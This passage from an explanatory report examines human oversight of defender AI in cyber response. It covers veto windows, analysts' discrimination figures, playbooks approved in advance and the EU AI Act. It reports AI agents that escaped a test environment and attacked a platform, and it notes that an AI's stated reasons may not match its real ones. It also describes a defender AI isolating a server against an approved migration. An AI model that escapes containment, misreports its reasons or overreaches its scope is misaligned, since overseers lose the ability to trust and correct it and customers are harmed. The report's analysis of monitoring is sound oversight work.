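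The result also depends on how many proposals are unsound. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated a system that automatically isolated users and machines when a language model was confident that they were malicious. The system took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity that resembled an attack, such as an engineer's work during an incident. The simulation covered only two days, so the 12.5% rate is rough. If it applied to the example, 125 of the 1,000 actions would be unsound. Giving reasons would add about 16 wrong approvals and prevent about 26 wrong vetoes, so it would reduce total harm only if a wrong approval did less than 1.7 times as much harm as a wrong veto.

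A small improvement in discrimination would change the calculation considerably. The next table goes back to 20 unsound actions in 1,000 and assumes that the overseer with reasons always approves 98% of the sound ones:

| Effect of reasons on d′ | Unsound actions approved | Wrong approvals | Reasons pay off if a wrong approval costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.5 | 92.4% | 18.5 | 6.6 wrong vetoes |
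| No change | 82.5% | 16.5 | 12 wrong vetoes |
| Rises by 0.1 | 79.8% | 16.0 | 15 wrong vetoes |
| Rises by 0.2 | 76.9% | 15.4 | 21 wrong vetoes |
| Rises by 0.3 | 73.7% | 14.7 | 40 wrong vetoes |
| Rises by 0.41 | 70.0% | 14.0 | Any amount |

The more detailed screen in the 2024 vehicle experiment raised d′ by 0.34, and a gain of that size would make it worthwhile to show reasons for all but the most damaging actions. Written explanations of used-car prices raised d′ by 0.08, which may have been due to chance. The fall of 0.5 is about as large as the fall among people judging programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

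A company would struggle to tell from its own records which row it was in, because with only 20 unsound actions, the difference between 14 and 16.5 wrong approvals could easily be luck. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests planting test anomalies and recording how quickly and accurately staff respond. The planted anomalies would supply more unsound cases.

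However, planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem proposes a ratio that could reveal this. It divides the share of the AI's own mistakes that a checker misses by the share of independently planted mistakes the checker misses. If analysts approved 80% of the AI's own unsound proposals but only 40% of the planted ones, the ratio would be 2. Either the analysts would be sharing the AI's blind spots or its reasons would be swaying them, and the planted tests would make their oversight look better than it was.

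### The case for giving reasons anyway

Wrong vetoes can do serious harm. In the example, an overseer who sees reasons approves about 29 sound actions that they would otherwise have stopped, any of which may be a response to an attack in progress. Attacks are also getting faster. *BlueSTAR* (2026) cites a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, in which AI agents took thousands of actions at machine speed. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the attackers were OpenAI models that had got out of a test environment. An analyst who stops a sound action to investigate may not get another chance to approve it.

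Reasons can also help people review decisions afterwards, when they have hours instead of seconds. Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a defender AI detects bulk file renaming on an important server, assumes that it is ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming is part of an approved migration, and the isolation interrupts a service that customers use. A stored reason that mentioned the renaming but not the migration would help reviewers discover that nobody had given the AI the migration schedule.

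The AI's stated reason isn't enough for such a review, because it may not be the real reason for the AI's decision. Kang and colleagues recommend also recording the AI's inputs, software version, confidence scores and commands, along with any overrides, in a store that the AI can't rewrite. The six agencies suggest adding software that checks for differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does.

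Organisations also have to answer for what their AI does. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) advises buyers to ask whether an AI can explain its recommendations in a way defenders can audit and defend. An analyst who had no access to the reasons for an action can hardly answer for letting it run.

For later review and accountability, though, the AI only needs to record its reason and make it available. Only the reduction in wrong vetoes depends on the analyst reading the reason during the countdown. A company could keep the full reason one click away and use the 30 seconds to show a fact that might reveal a mistake, such as a migration scheduled for that night. This would probably prevent fewer wrong vetoes than showing the reason, so it suits actions for which wrong approvals are especially harmful.

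### Approving response plans in advance

A company can also ask people to judge the AI's reasons before an attack, when they have time to check them. Security teams already write step-by-step responses, called playbooks, that software carries out automatically. *BlueSTAR* notes that analysts still decide which alerts are real and which response to choose. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person should define in advance which actions the AI may take at machine speed, all of them reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. People would audit these actions afterwards. Any other action would need approval first or be forbidden.

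A plan for the file server might let the AI disconnect the server if it sends more than 30 gigabytes to an address with no known owner, no backup or migration is scheduled, and staff can reconnect it within ten minutes. Staff could run this rule against a year of past transfers and count how many backups it would have interrupted. This would check the reasoning against known outcomes, which nobody can do in a 30-second veto window.

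Kang and colleagues set such limits along four dimensions: the systems affected, the time, the sensitivity of the data and the kind of response. In their example, the AI may isolate test machines by itself but needs two people's approval to isolate customer-facing services. If its information about planned changes is missing or out of date, it may only give advice. It may never revoke credentials across the organisation.

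There is little evidence that people judge plans better than single actions. Claude Code users often reject plans, but this doesn't show that they judge them more accurately. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance stopped less of the agent's overreach than people who decided on every action. Security staff might do better if they can test their rules on past alerts. Ghanem and Kang's team argue for setting limits in advance but have not tested them on working analysts.

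A plan can also contain mistakes. In the migration case, the company's limits didn't mention the migration, so the AI would repeat the mistake whenever the same situation arose. Attackers who learn a fixed rule can keep their transfers just below 30 gigabytes, or deliberately trigger the rule to take a server offline. Kang and colleagues would therefore require staff to rehearse undoing each automated action, and would suspend the AI's authority if a rehearsal failed or took too long.

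Some urgent proposals will fall outside any plan. In those cases, the AI could take a milder, reversible step while the analyst investigates. It might slow the file server's outgoing traffic, which would delay a backup without cancelling it, and give the analyst five minutes to find out who owns the address.

The simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* suggests that a five-minute veto window may be an acceptable delay. Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 when a simulated person reviewed every alert. But it contained fewer attacks, 17 of 73 compared with 32, partly because the model dismissed some real attacks as harmless. The two medians cover different sets of attacks, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much time human review adds.

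### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

Official guidance on automated cyber response favours advance approval over countdowns. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to let AI act alone only when the action is narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible, and to require human approval for high-impact actions. The joint guidance from the six agencies recommends that AI agents take no high-impact action without prior human approval, and that they stop and ask a person when uncertain. An expired countdown doesn't show that anyone approved the action. Under this guidance, a veto window can be an extra safeguard on minor, reversible actions, but it can't replace approval for shutting down an important service.

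Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a different approach, which a veto window could satisfy more easily. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. The article doesn't require a written reason for every recommendation or set a minimum review time, but an analyst with only 30 seconds may be unable to interpret the output, even with a stop button. The "safe state" requirement is also hard to apply to a defender AI, because halting it leaves the server connected, which is safe only if the transfer is a backup.

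The article also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. In a vehicle simulation, reminders to be careful failed to improve people's use of advice. The EDPS checklist, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, goes further than the article, calling for realistic review times, limits on workload and regular tests of how people decide without the system.

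These duties don't yet apply, and may never apply to most defender AIs. The National Law Review reports that the EU has postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, until 2 December 2027. According to the Act's introductory text (*Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*), components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, the category that makes infrastructure systems high-risk.

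The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an example of such an exempt system, an AI that watches an energy grid's communication networks and only alerts security staff. It works independently of the systems that control the physical grid. A defender AI that could disconnect those control systems would go beyond the example, so its legal position is less clear. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.
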